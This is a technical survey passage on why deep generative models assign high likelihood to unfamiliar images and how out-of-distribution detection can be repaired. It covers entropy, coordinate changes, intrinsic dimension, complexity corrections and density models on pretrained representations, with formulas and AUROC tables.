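The reversal is worse under the Gaussian than under the deep model, but the Gaussian detects SVHN well with a different test. Wang and colleagues concluded that a bad likelihood ranking does not by itself prove that a model is badly calibrated.

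The linear model evidently does so well because the benchmarks' image collections differ in low-level texture. When Wang and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with it, the white-noise test reached only 0.58 with the deep model and 0.60 with the Gaussian. It reached 0.84 on the residuals from a VAE's reconstructions.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, apply the same idea in the latent space of a continuous normalising flow, which transforms data into Gaussian noise by solving a differential equation. An inlier image's $D$ latent values should look like $D$ independent draws from a standard normal. They check the shape of the values' distribution and their correlations separately and use whichever result is more abnormal. In comparisons across datasets, this outperformed both the likelihood and the typicality test on single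 images.

### Entropy

Varied data get a lower average likelihood than uniform data even from a model that fits both perfectly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, based their explanation of the reversal on a standard identity. For data from a distribution $q$ and a model $p_\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -H[q]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

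The log-likelihood $\log p_\theta(x)$ equals $\log q(x)$ minus $\log\big(q(x)/p_\theta(x)\big)$. Averaged over $x$ drawn from $q$, the first term is minus the entropy of $q$, and the second is the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$.

During training the entropy is a constant and only the KL divergence changes, so it is easy to forget about the entropy. It matters when one compares two datasets. With $p^*$ for the training distribution, the reversal occurs whenever

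$$H[q]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta) < H[p^*]+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The Gaussian example satisfies this. In nats per dimension, the training data have an entropy of 1.419 and, since the model is perfect, a KL divergence of 0. The unfamiliar data have an entropy of 0.726 and a KL divergence of 0.318, which add up to 1.044, less than the training data's 1.419. Their KL divergence is 0.318 higher, but their entropy is 0.693 lower. If the roles are swapped, so that the model fits the narrow data, the wide data have an entropy of 1.419 and a KL divergence of 0.807. Both terms are then higher for the unfamiliar data, which is why the reversal occurs in only one direction.

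The identity concerns averages, and an average gap could come from a minority of points. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to rule this out when the gap is large. If the two groups' log-likelihoods differ by $\mu$ on average and their variances sum to $\sigma^2$, a random unfamiliar point has a higher likelihood than a random familiar one with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 dimensions, $\mu$ is 1,152 and $\sigma^2$ is 1,632, so the probability is at least 99.8%.

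For photographs, the argument is qualitative. CIFAR-10 is visibly more varied than SVHN, so it presumably has higher entropy, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure either entropy, which is hard in high dimensions. The 2018 Glow measurements give a partial check. SVHN's entropy is at most the number of bits the SVHN-trained Glow used to encode it, and the CIFAR-10-trained Glow used 0.33 bits per dimension more. The CIFAR-10 model's KL divergence from SVHN is at least that large, about 1,000 bits per image. The model therefore fits SVHN poorly, even though it encodes SVHN images in few bits.

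The identity also explains why the typicality test misses some outliers. The test corrects for the entropy of the training data but not of the new data. If the new data's entropy and KL divergence add up to the same total as the training data's, the average likelihoods are equal and the test does not flag the new data.

### Coordinates

The density of a point depends on the units and coordinates that describe it. The change-of-variables formula behind normalising flows holds for any invertible change of coordinates. In one dimension, a map $f$ divides the density at $x$ by $|f'(x)|$, the absolute value of its slope there. For example, a card issuer could record purchase amounts in dollars or as logarithms. Switching to logarithms multiplies the density at each amount by the amount itself, so a $1,000 purchase gains a factor of 100 over a $10 purchase. A rule that flags low-density points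 may then flag different purchases, even though only the way of recording them has changed.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that, even with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether something is an outlier should not depend on which invertible description of it the analyst chose. Neither the density rule nor the typicality test meets this requirement.

A change of variables can erase the density difference between an outlier and a typical point, as the standard normal distribution shows. Its density is 0.399 at $x=0$ and 0.0044 at $x=3$, a ratio of 90 to 1, and a density threshold that keeps 95% of the probability flags the point at 3. Suppose each point is instead described by $z=\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function, the probability of a value below $x$. The point at 0 becomes 0.5 and the point at 3 becomes 0.99865. The slope of $\Phi$ at $x$ is the density at $x$, so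 dividing by it gives a density of 1 at both points. The map is invertible and loses no information, but no density threshold can now tell the two points apart. The typicality test cannot either, because every point's negative log-density is 0 and so is the entropy. A similar map turns practically any distribution in any number of dimensions into a uniform one.

It is possible to go further than levelling the densities. For any continuous positive score $s(x)$ that stays above some minimum, Le Lan and Dinh construct coordinates in which the density at every point equals $s(x)$. In one dimension the map is

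$$f(x)=\int_0^x \frac{p_X(t)}{s(t)}\,dt .$$

An invertible change of variables with slope $p_X(x)/s(x)$ gives the data a new density, $p_X(x)$ divided by that slope, which equals $s(x)$. If the score $s$ is highest at the outliers, the perfect density in the new coordinates is also highest there.

Fixing the distribution in the new coordinates, as flows do when they map data to a standard Gaussian, does not prevent this in two or more dimensions. A second construction first maps the data to a uniform distribution. It then rotates a disc that contains an inlier and an outlier on opposite sides of its centre, by an angle that shrinks to zero at the edge, so that the two points change places. The rotation preserves area, so the distribution stays uniform. Undoing the first step restores the original distribution, with the densities of the inlier and the outlier exchanged.

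Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that nobody processes data this way in practice, but they argue that ordinary formats also involve arbitrary choices, such as how a camera responds to light or how software shrinks an image. Their example uses plain pixel values from an image of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are some shade of black with brightness between 0 and 10, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a dark grey just above 10. A person would pick out the white pixels, but these all fall in a tiny range of colours, so their density is about $10^{-3}$, the same as that of the blacks. Only the dark grey has a lower density, at $10^{-4}$.

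The argument shows that whether density flags outliers depends on the coordinates as well as on the model, but not that it will fail on any particular dataset. Scores that divide one density by another avoid the problem, because the slope of the map appears in both and cancels. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) makes the same observation. However, ratios need a second distribution, and choosing one amounts to guessing what the outliers look like. Bishop made such a guess in his original rule by assuming that novel inputs were spread uniformly.

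### No score beats chance on every kind of outlier

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, agree that outliers cannot be detected without assumptions about them. They prove that for any score, even one computed with perfect knowledge of the inlier distribution $P$, there are other distributions on which the score does no better than chance.

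A score reduces an image of thousands of numbers to a single number, so many different images share each value. The proof uses this to build a distribution $Q$ that gives each score value the same frequency as $P$ does, but favours some images over others among those that share a value. $Q$ therefore differs from $P$, but samples from both have exactly the same distribution of scores. At any threshold, the test flags the same fraction of both, and the AUROC is 0.5.

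Their illustration uses a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and scores samples by log-density, which depends only on distance from the origin. One outlier distribution takes Gaussian samples and flips the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs, which leaves two quadrants of the plane empty. Another moves every sample onto a diagonal line at the same distance from the origin. The differences are visible in a plot, but the log-densities match those of the Gaussian exactly. The typicality test also fails because it uses only the log-density.

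The theorem still allows for many detectors that work on the outliers people care about. Later work has looked for assumptions that make detection possible. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved more impossibility theorems but found that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, studied the natural assumption that inliers and outliers never occupy the same points. This assumption alone does not make detection learnable from samples, since infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite sample. Detection does become learnable if a minimum distance separates the two groups, or if the groups do not overlap and one of them has a density that cannot change too abruptly.

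### The case for estimation error

Zhang and colleagues argue that the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce an image of a house number. If so, the true density at such images is zero, a perfect model would detect them all, and the trained models have estimated the density wrongly. Changing coordinates does not undermine this argument, because a density of zero stays zero in any coordinates.

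They raise three objections to the typical-set account, including that it requires images of house numbers to be possible, though very rare, samples from CIFAR-10, and that no detector can be perfect when two distributions overlap. The objection about overlap is weaker than it sounds, because in the Gaussian example the two distributions overlap everywhere, yet a threshold on distance from the centre makes almost no mistakes.

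Another objection is that, when the distributions overlap, a wrong model can detect outliers better than a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues treated a published Glow as the true density and trained a second, smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples for only 50 epochs. The second model was worse by the usual measure, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45. But when the unfamiliar images were CelebA faces, its AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density. This is a problem for judging models by how well they detect outliers, but it does not show that overlap is absent in real data.

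The last objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In the coin example, replacing one of its sequences of 75 heads and 25 tails with the sequence of 100 heads gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. Small size and high probability therefore cannot be reasons to prefer the typical set.

Any account that attributes the failure to model error must explain why the models never generate house numbers. Zhang and colleagues answer that a very small total error can still make detection fail. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million items, so that each has probability $10^{-6}$, and a model moves 1% of the probability onto 10,000 items that can never occur. Each impossible item gets $0.01/10{,}000=10^{-6}$, while each real item keeps $0.99\times10^{-6}$, so the model ranks every impossible item above every real one. But 99% of its samples are real,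 and its average loss rises by only 0.01 nats, from 13.82 to 13.83. With 100 impossible items, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to produce the same ranking, and the loss rises by 0.0001 nats.

The important condition is that the unfamiliar items are few compared with the real ones. That is plausible for images, since far more pixel combinations make a textured picture than a smooth one. Maximum-likelihood training also does little to prevent the error, because it severely penalises a model for giving a real image no density but barely penalises it for putting a little density elsewhere.

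Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ models to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST clothing images while lowering that of MNIST digits. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, and the average log-likelihood of the clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The architecture can therefore represent a good density that also rejects digits, but ordinary training does not produce it. This training needed the digits in advance, so it cannot be used to detect unknown outliers. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that typicality tests succeed because they correct for this kind of error, treating an unusually high likelihood as evidence that the model is wrong at that point.

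Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede part of this. If the inliers and outliers did not overlap and the model were perfect, the KL divergence in their identity would be infinite and the likelihood of the outliers would vanish. Nobody observes that, so they accept that model fit may be part of the problem. Le Lan and Dinh are more sceptical that there is no overlap, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to either image collection makes its density positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the assumption of no overlap untestable.

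A model can be correct to give unfamiliar images a high likelihood. Wang and colleagues trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and treated its distribution as the true one. They then made outliers by setting half of the VAE's hidden vector to zero, which gave images with higher density under the VAE. A PixelCNN++ trained on 80,000 samples from the VAE correctly gave these outliers a higher likelihood than ordinary samples. An energy-based model, a type that had sometimes looked better on the usual pairs of image datasets, gave the two groups likelihoods that overlapped far more than the true ones. So a model may pass the usual test because its density estimate is inaccurate. *Resultant* (2024) still described the cause of the failure as unresolved.

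The assumption of no overlap is false for a mixed training set, because the outliers are among the data and the true density at each of them is positive. It can even be higher than at the inliers. Suppose 1% of the card issuer's purchases are frauds, the honest purchases follow a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions, and the frauds form a distant cluster with half that spread in every dimension. Halving the spread multiplies the density by $2^{10}=1024$, and the 1% share divides it by about 100, so a typical fraud has about ten times the density of a typical honest purchase. Even a model with no estimation error would therefore assign higher likelihood to typical frauds than to typical honest purchases.

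## 2020–2025: What trained networks measure instead, and repairs to the score

Researchers still had to explain why trained networks, which only approximate the true density, give images of house numbers a higher likelihood than images of dogs. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined the layers of flows trained on clean image sets. They concluded that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same in all structured images, and learn little about what the images show.

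Like Zhang and colleagues, they argue that training barely constrains the density away from the training data, and they prove it for any bounded density and any finite set of other images. They draw a ball around each training image, small enough that the balls together hold at most half the probability. They keep the density inside the balls and move the remaining probability into a small region around the other images, where the density can be as high as they like. The old and new densities have the same training loss. Which density training finds depends on the model's inductive biases, the preferences that its architecture and training procedure build in.

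### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues mainly studied RealNVP, an earlier relative of Glow. Like Glow's, its coupling layers use one part of the image, $x_{\text{id}}$, to shift and scale the other part, $x_{\text{change}}$:

$$y = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\cdot \exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big).$$

A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$. The log-determinant is the sum of the values of $s$, so large scales increase this term of the likelihood, but they also push the outputs away from zero, where the Gaussian latent density is low. A large scale therefore raises the overall likelihood only if the shift almost cancels the pixel, so $-t$ must accurately predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones.

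Suppose this prediction is typically off by $r$ for one pixel. Ignoring later layers and a constant, the pixel adds about $s-\tfrac12 r^2e^{2s}$ to the log-likelihood. This is greatest at $e^s=1/r$, where it equals $-\log r-\tfrac12$, so halving the error adds $\log 2$ nats, or one bit. Constant-volume flows have no scale, but small errors still bring their outputs closer to zero and so raise the likelihood.

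RealNVP normally hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, usually of a similar colour. A flow trained on clothing could therefore accurately fill in the hidden pixels of a handwritten digit. The scales were especially large in the background and in patches of a single colour, which are common in MNIST and SVHN.

Flows can also predict pixels without using their neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the checkerboard mask with masks that hide the top or bottom half of the image. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the next two layers reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly, even when a flow trained on clothing was given images of digits. The first layer had encoded information about the top half into the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it, a mechanism called "coupling layer co-adaptation".

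Kirichenko and colleagues obstructed these mechanisms by putting a narrow bottleneck into the network that computes $s$ and $t$. This lowered the likelihood of MNIST and left that of FashionMNIST unchanged. With bottlenecks of 50 and 10 dimensions, FashionMNIST had a much higher likelihood than MNIST. For models trained on CelebA, the same change narrowed the gap, but SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood.

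Training a flow to reject one kind of outlier did not generalise to another. A flow trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA separated the two, but it gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

### Simple images score higher

If Kirichenko and colleagues are right, images with large uniform areas should generally have a high likelihood, whatever the training set. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) had already attributed the reversal to the complexity of the input. The usual measure of complexity is the size of the image file after lossless compression, divided by the number of values in the image.

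Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, varied image complexity directly. They made one series by smoothing CIFAR-10 images or adding noise to them, and another by smoothing pure noise to different degrees. They ran both through five flow architectures trained on CIFAR-10. Simpler images had a higher latent density in all ten combinations of series and architecture. In the three architectures whose volume term can vary, that term was also higher for simpler images.

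Osada and colleagues use this to explain why some outliers pass a typicality test. The latent vectors of SVHN images have a length of about 55.4, which puts them on the typical shell. The researchers suggest that SVHN's unfamiliarity increases this length, that its simplicity reduces it, and that the two effects happen to cancel. A test based on the length had an AUROC of 0.479 on SVHN, although it detected much simpler images, whose latent vectors lie well inside the shell.

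They addressed this by treating complexity as a second variable. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to pairs of complexity and latent log-density from the training images, and flagged new images whose pair was improbable. With ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.935 for SVHN and 0.999 for CelebA. Complexity alone could not separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and latent density alone could not separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

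The higher likelihood of simple images does not come from simple images in the training data. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* reports that a Glow retrained on only the lowest-density tenth of CIFAR-10, which consists of the most complex images, ranked the test images by density in almost the same order as the original model (rank correlation 1.00). A Glow trained on a single complex image still had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the original. PixelCNN++ also kept its ranking when trained on a tenth of the data, but its correlation was only 0.13 when it was trained on a single image. An untrained Glow already had a correlation of 0.48 with the trained one, so part of the effect comes from the architecture.

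The same work tested the variance explanation proposed in 2018. Adding faint noise to SVHN raised its pixel variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, yet SVHN's likelihood under Glow fell below CIFAR-10's. A formula that depends only on means and variances cannot account for this, but pixel prediction can, because the noise cannot be predicted from neighbouring pixels.

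### High density in a tiny volume

Pixel prediction explains why simple images score well, but not why the models never generate them. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain this by the number of directions in which the data can vary, which they call the local intrinsic dimension. A point on a curve has a local intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the curve runs through a space of thousands of dimensions.

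As in the Gaussian example, a dense region contains almost no probability if its volume is small enough, and a region thin in most directions has very little volume. Suppose a model in three dimensions puts nearly all its probability into a flat disc, with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and $10^{-7}$ in the third. It puts the remaining millionth into a distant needle, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and $10^{-7}$ in the other two. The density at the centre of the needle is ten times that at the centre of the disc, but only one sample in a million comes from the needle.

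On this account, MNIST digits are the needle and clothing images the disc, because the digits vary in fewer directions. This also explains why the reversal does not occur when the two datasets are swapped. If the outliers varied in more directions than the training data, a high density over them would give them a large total probability, and the model would generate them.

Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that the true density at such outliers is close to zero, but they do not attribute the model's high likelihood there to a poor overall fit. Their flow trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST digits a notably higher likelihood than its own samples. Those samples come from the model's distribution, so a mismatch between the model and the training data cannot be the cause of their lower likelihood. To explain why the model assigns high density to real digits rather than other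 thin regions, they rely on Kirichenko and colleagues' work on local pixel correlations.

Their test accepts an image as an inlier only if its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension both exceed set thresholds. It therefore rejects images with a high likelihood but a low dimension, which a test of likelihood alone would accept.

For a flow, the estimated dimension is the number of singular values above a cut-off in the Jacobian of the map from latent vectors to images. Each singular value measures how far the image moves when the latent vector moves in one direction. The cut-off is chosen without outliers, by matching the estimates on training images to a standard nearest-neighbour estimate. For diffusion models, the estimate is a similar count based on the learned denoising directions.

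The table gives AUROCs. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two-part test | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two-part test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
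| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The gains are large on the standard reversals and modest on CelebA. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate and the AUROC uses the best pair at each rate, which nobody could choose without examples of the outliers. Using the best pair also means that the two-part test can never do worse than likelihood in this table, since a low enough dimension threshold turns it into the ordinary likelihood test.

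### Corrected scores

Other repairs keep the likelihood and subtract an estimate of whatever inflates it. Ren and colleagues trained a second model on noisy copies of the training images, in which the noise damages the objects more than the background. Subtracting the second model's log-likelihood from the original's should cancel the background's contribution. They reported significant gains on images and DNA sequences. When Kamkari and colleagues applied the method to their flow, the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST rose from 0.073 to 0.666.

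Serrà and colleagues subtract an image's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood, both in bits. A general-purpose compressor behaves like a density model for images of every kind, so the difference is a log-likelihood ratio. On Kamkari and colleagues' flow, this correction raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.835 with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and SVHN as the outliers. With the datasets swapped, it lowered the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.771, because the outliers were then the more complex images, and subtracting the compressed size lowers the outlier score more for complex images.

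Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found that many existing corrections fail on VAEs. Their score retunes the encoder for one input at a time, with the decoder fixed, and measures how much the likelihood bound improves. The trained encoder already suits inliers, so the bound improves less for them than for outliers. The score gave the best overall results of those they compared on VAEs.

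Each correction has a drawback. Bomatter and colleagues point out that a background model needs suitable data of its own, that some kinds of data have no suitable compressor, and that likelihood regret requires extra optimisation for every input.

Kim and Yoon correct the likelihood by perturbing inputs more strongly the less they resemble a stored set of inliers. This lowers the likelihood of outliers without retraining the flow. The correction still works when the flow receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that much of the detection comes from the comparison with the stored inliers.

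### Likelihood on learned representations

Since 2025, the main case for likelihood has depended on training the density model on representations of images instead of the images themselves. An encoder, a network already trained on some other task, turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation or embedding. The density model learns the distribution of the inliers' representations.

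In 2020, Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP models on image embeddings from an encoder trained on ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.060 for a model trained on pixels and 0.733 for one trained on embeddings. With CelebA as the training set, it rose from 0.063 to 0.9999. The embeddings had 1,792 dimensions and the images had 3,072, so the reduction in dimensions probably doesn't fully explain the improvement.

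Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, tested the idea on a much larger scale with a diffusion model. Such a model learns, at every noise level, the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. These directions define a differential equation that carries a representation $z(0)$ smoothly to a point $z(1)$ in a simple noise distribution $p_1$. The log-likelihood follows from a continuous version of the formula for flows:

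$$\log p_0(z(0)) = \log p_1(z(1)) + \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot f_\theta(z(t),t)\,dt .$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the velocity along the path. Its divergence, $\nabla\cdot f_\theta$, measures how fast a small volume around the point expands, and takes the place of the log-determinant. Ding and colleagues confirmed that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still assigns higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images, but found that a model trained on CIFAR-10 representations does not.

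The main benchmark used ImageNet photographs as inliers and four other collections as outliers. The table gives the average AUROC for three methods that need no class labels of their own. Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far a representation lies from those of the inliers. The residual method measures how much of a representation falls outside the directions in which the inliers mainly vary.

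| Encoder | Encoder trained with labels | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | yes | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.929 |
| Swin | yes | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.929 |
| DeiT | yes | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.842 |
| RepVGG | yes | 0.820 | 0.878 | 0.842 |
| ResNet-50d | yes | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.870 |
| BiT | yes | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.841 |
| DINOv2 | no | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| DINO | no | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
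| MAE | no | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |

When Ding and colleagues also gave the diffusion model the class that the ViT encoder predicted, its AUROC rose to 0.964, slightly above the 0.962 of the best competing method that uses class information.

Ding and colleagues conclude that "likelihood is not inherently flawed" and that properties of pixel space cause the failure. The table supports this in that likelihood does far better than chance with most encoders. However, it ranked first of the three scores only with ViT and DINOv2, and last with the other seven encoders. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that likelihood is weaker with convolutional encoders (RepVGG, ResNet-50d and BiT) and suggest that these encoders' longer representations may need a larger density model.

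Ding and colleagues trained many diffusion models on DINOv2 representations, varying the models' depth, learning rate and training length. The models that fitted the inliers better also detected outliers better. In pixel space, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues had found cases where a worse model detected outliers better.

### Confirmation and dispute

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) ran a similar test in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, with mixed results. They first sharpened Bishop's argument by proving that density gives the best possible AUROC in any space where the outliers are spread uniformly. Whether a given encoder produces such a space has to be tested empirically.

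Researchers trained diffusion models on representations from ResNet-18 classifiers and compared them with six established outlier-detection methods. The table gives AUROCs for "near" outliers, which resemble the training images, and "far" outliers, which differ more.

| Training images | Outliers | Diffusion likelihood | Single Gaussian | Best established method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
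| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.935 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.638 | 0.772 | 0.939 |

The likelihood was competitive on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it was close to chance for near outliers and worse than a single Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly tuned for 200 classes. In one of their comparisons, the likelihoods of inliers and outliers were inseparable after 59 epochs (passes through the training data) but had separated after 1,999.

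Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, found that the encoder matters more than the density model. They fitted one Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the inliers' representations and scored each new input by

$$S(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

The log-density of the Gaussian is $-\tfrac12 S(z)$ plus a constant, so the squared Mahalanobis distance $S(z)$ gives the same ranking as the Gaussian's likelihood. Barkley and colleagues compared this score with a typicality score from a small diffusion model trained on the same representations. They used three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, as encoders, without retraining them. The table gives AUROCs, with near outliers for ImageNet-200.

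| DINOv3 encoder | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Gaussian | ImageNet-200, Gaussian | ImageNet-200, diffusion typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| Base | 0.923 | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| Large | 0.970 | 0.887 | 0.882 |

Against SVHN, a Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 representations reached an AUROC between 0.983 and 0.997, while a diffusion model's likelihood on CIFAR-10 pixels reached 0.091. On NINCO, one of the near-outlier collections for ImageNet-200, the Gaussian reached 0.908 with the large encoder, compared with 0.503 for Järve and colleagues' diffusion likelihood with ResNet-18. The trend was similar in language, where the Gaussian's AUROC on requests to a virtual assistant rose from 0.791 with the older model BERT to 0.903 with Qwen3-4B.

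These results support Ding and colleagues' claim that density can flag outliers, but they weaken the case for an elaborate density model. Järve and colleagues' Gaussian did worse than their diffusion model on CIFAR-10, but unlike Barkley and colleagues' Gaussian, it ignored correlations between the numbers in a representation.

*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* reports that density estimates built from DINOv2 and I-JEPA, two encoders trained without labels, also rank simple ImageNet pictures highest. This is compatible with Ding and colleagues' result because the scores differ. Ding and colleagues use the density of the representation alone. The other paper estimates the density of the image itself, which combines the density of the representation with a volume term for how much the encoder stretches the space around the image. In Glow, the volume term alone reproduces almost the entire ranking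 of CIFAR-10 images, with a rank correlation of 0.9975, so leaving it out may remove much of the preference for simple images.

Switching to representations also means choosing coordinates, and Le Lan and Dinh had shown that this choice can decide whether density detects outliers. Because an encoder discards information, no density model can detect an outlier whose representation matches an inlier's. Choosing an encoder therefore means assuming which differences matter. For example, Ding and colleagues trained on images of healthy tissue and looked for tumours. The likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images, but 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. The two rival methods also stayed near 0.61 with DINO.

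Comparisons with pixel models are not quite fair, because the encoder uses knowledge from a far larger dataset than the clean training set. Image resizing can also distort benchmarks. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging blurs images, and the detector was apparently responding to the blur. Barkley and colleagues guarded against this by shrinking all images in their small-image tests to the same size before enlarging them.

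Researchers who work without a pretrained encoder still treat the reversal as a limitation of likelihood. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises the existing corrections for reducing a model to one or a few numbers. Its method uses a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that computes probabilities, and keeps the likelihood response of each node. The method works on batches of inputs rather than single inputs.

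## 2023: Models trained on mixed data fit the inliers first

The fixes described so far need a training set free of outliers, which a card issuer with an unsorted log of purchases does not have. In 2023 Kim and colleagues reported that when a VAE is trained directly on mixed data, low likelihood does mark the outliers early in training. The idea came from research on classifiers, which learn correctly labelled examples before wrongly labelled ones.

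### Correct labels before wrong ones

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had shown that image classifiers can fit random labels. This raised the question of whether networks also learn real data by rote, one example at a time. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) that they do not. They trained a small network for one pass through the data from each of 100 different starting points, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, all the examples were about equally hard. They suggested that the easy examples follow simple patterns that many examples share.

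They then gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. The network learned the general patterns before the exceptions. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the network fitted the random labels.

According to *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024), correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient of the overall loss early in training, so for a while the network even predicts the true class of many mislabelled examples. Many methods for training on unreliable labels use this by assuming that examples whose loss stays small are probably labelled correctly, which *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls the small-loss hypothesis.

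The order of learning is less clear when the label errors follow a pattern. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared artificial label errors in CIFAR-10 with errors made by human annotators. Networks memorised the human errors more easily, which the paper attributes to people mislabelling misleading or ambiguous images. Outliers that resemble one another pose the same problem for outlier detection.

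### Inlier priority

An outlier is an unusual input rather than a wrong label, and an unsorted log has no labels. In 2019, *Effective End-to-end Unsupervised Outlier Detection via Inlier Priority of Discriminative Network* addressed this lack by creating labels. The method, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2022) describe at greater length in *E3Outlier*, applies a fixed set of operations to every image, such as rotating it or rearranging its patches, and trains a network to recognise which operation produced each result. The training set contains both inliers and outliers, which go through the same operations.

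If most of the images show horses, the network can learn where a horse's head and legs normally are and so recognise a rotated horse. This knowledge helps less with the few images of other things. The simplest outlier score is therefore the average probability that the network gives to the correct operation, with low values marking outliers. Although the network trains on both groups alike, it reduces the loss of the inliers first, a tendency that Wang and colleagues call "inlier priority".

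A calculation for a network with one hidden layer and random weights supports this. The expected squared length of the summed gradient is about $N_{\text{in}}^2\,Q$ for the inliers and $N_{\text{out}}^2\,Q$ for the outliers, where $N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inliers and outliers, and $Q$ is a constant that depends on the size of the network and the number of operations. With 950 inliers and 50 outliers, the inliers' sum is about 19 times as long.

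The calculation does not establish that the model fits the inliers first. A sum grows in proportion to the number of its terms only if the terms point in similar directions. Here they do because an untrained network responds in much the same way to any two images, including an inlier and an outlier. A step that lowers the inliers' loss would therefore lower the outliers' loss about as much.

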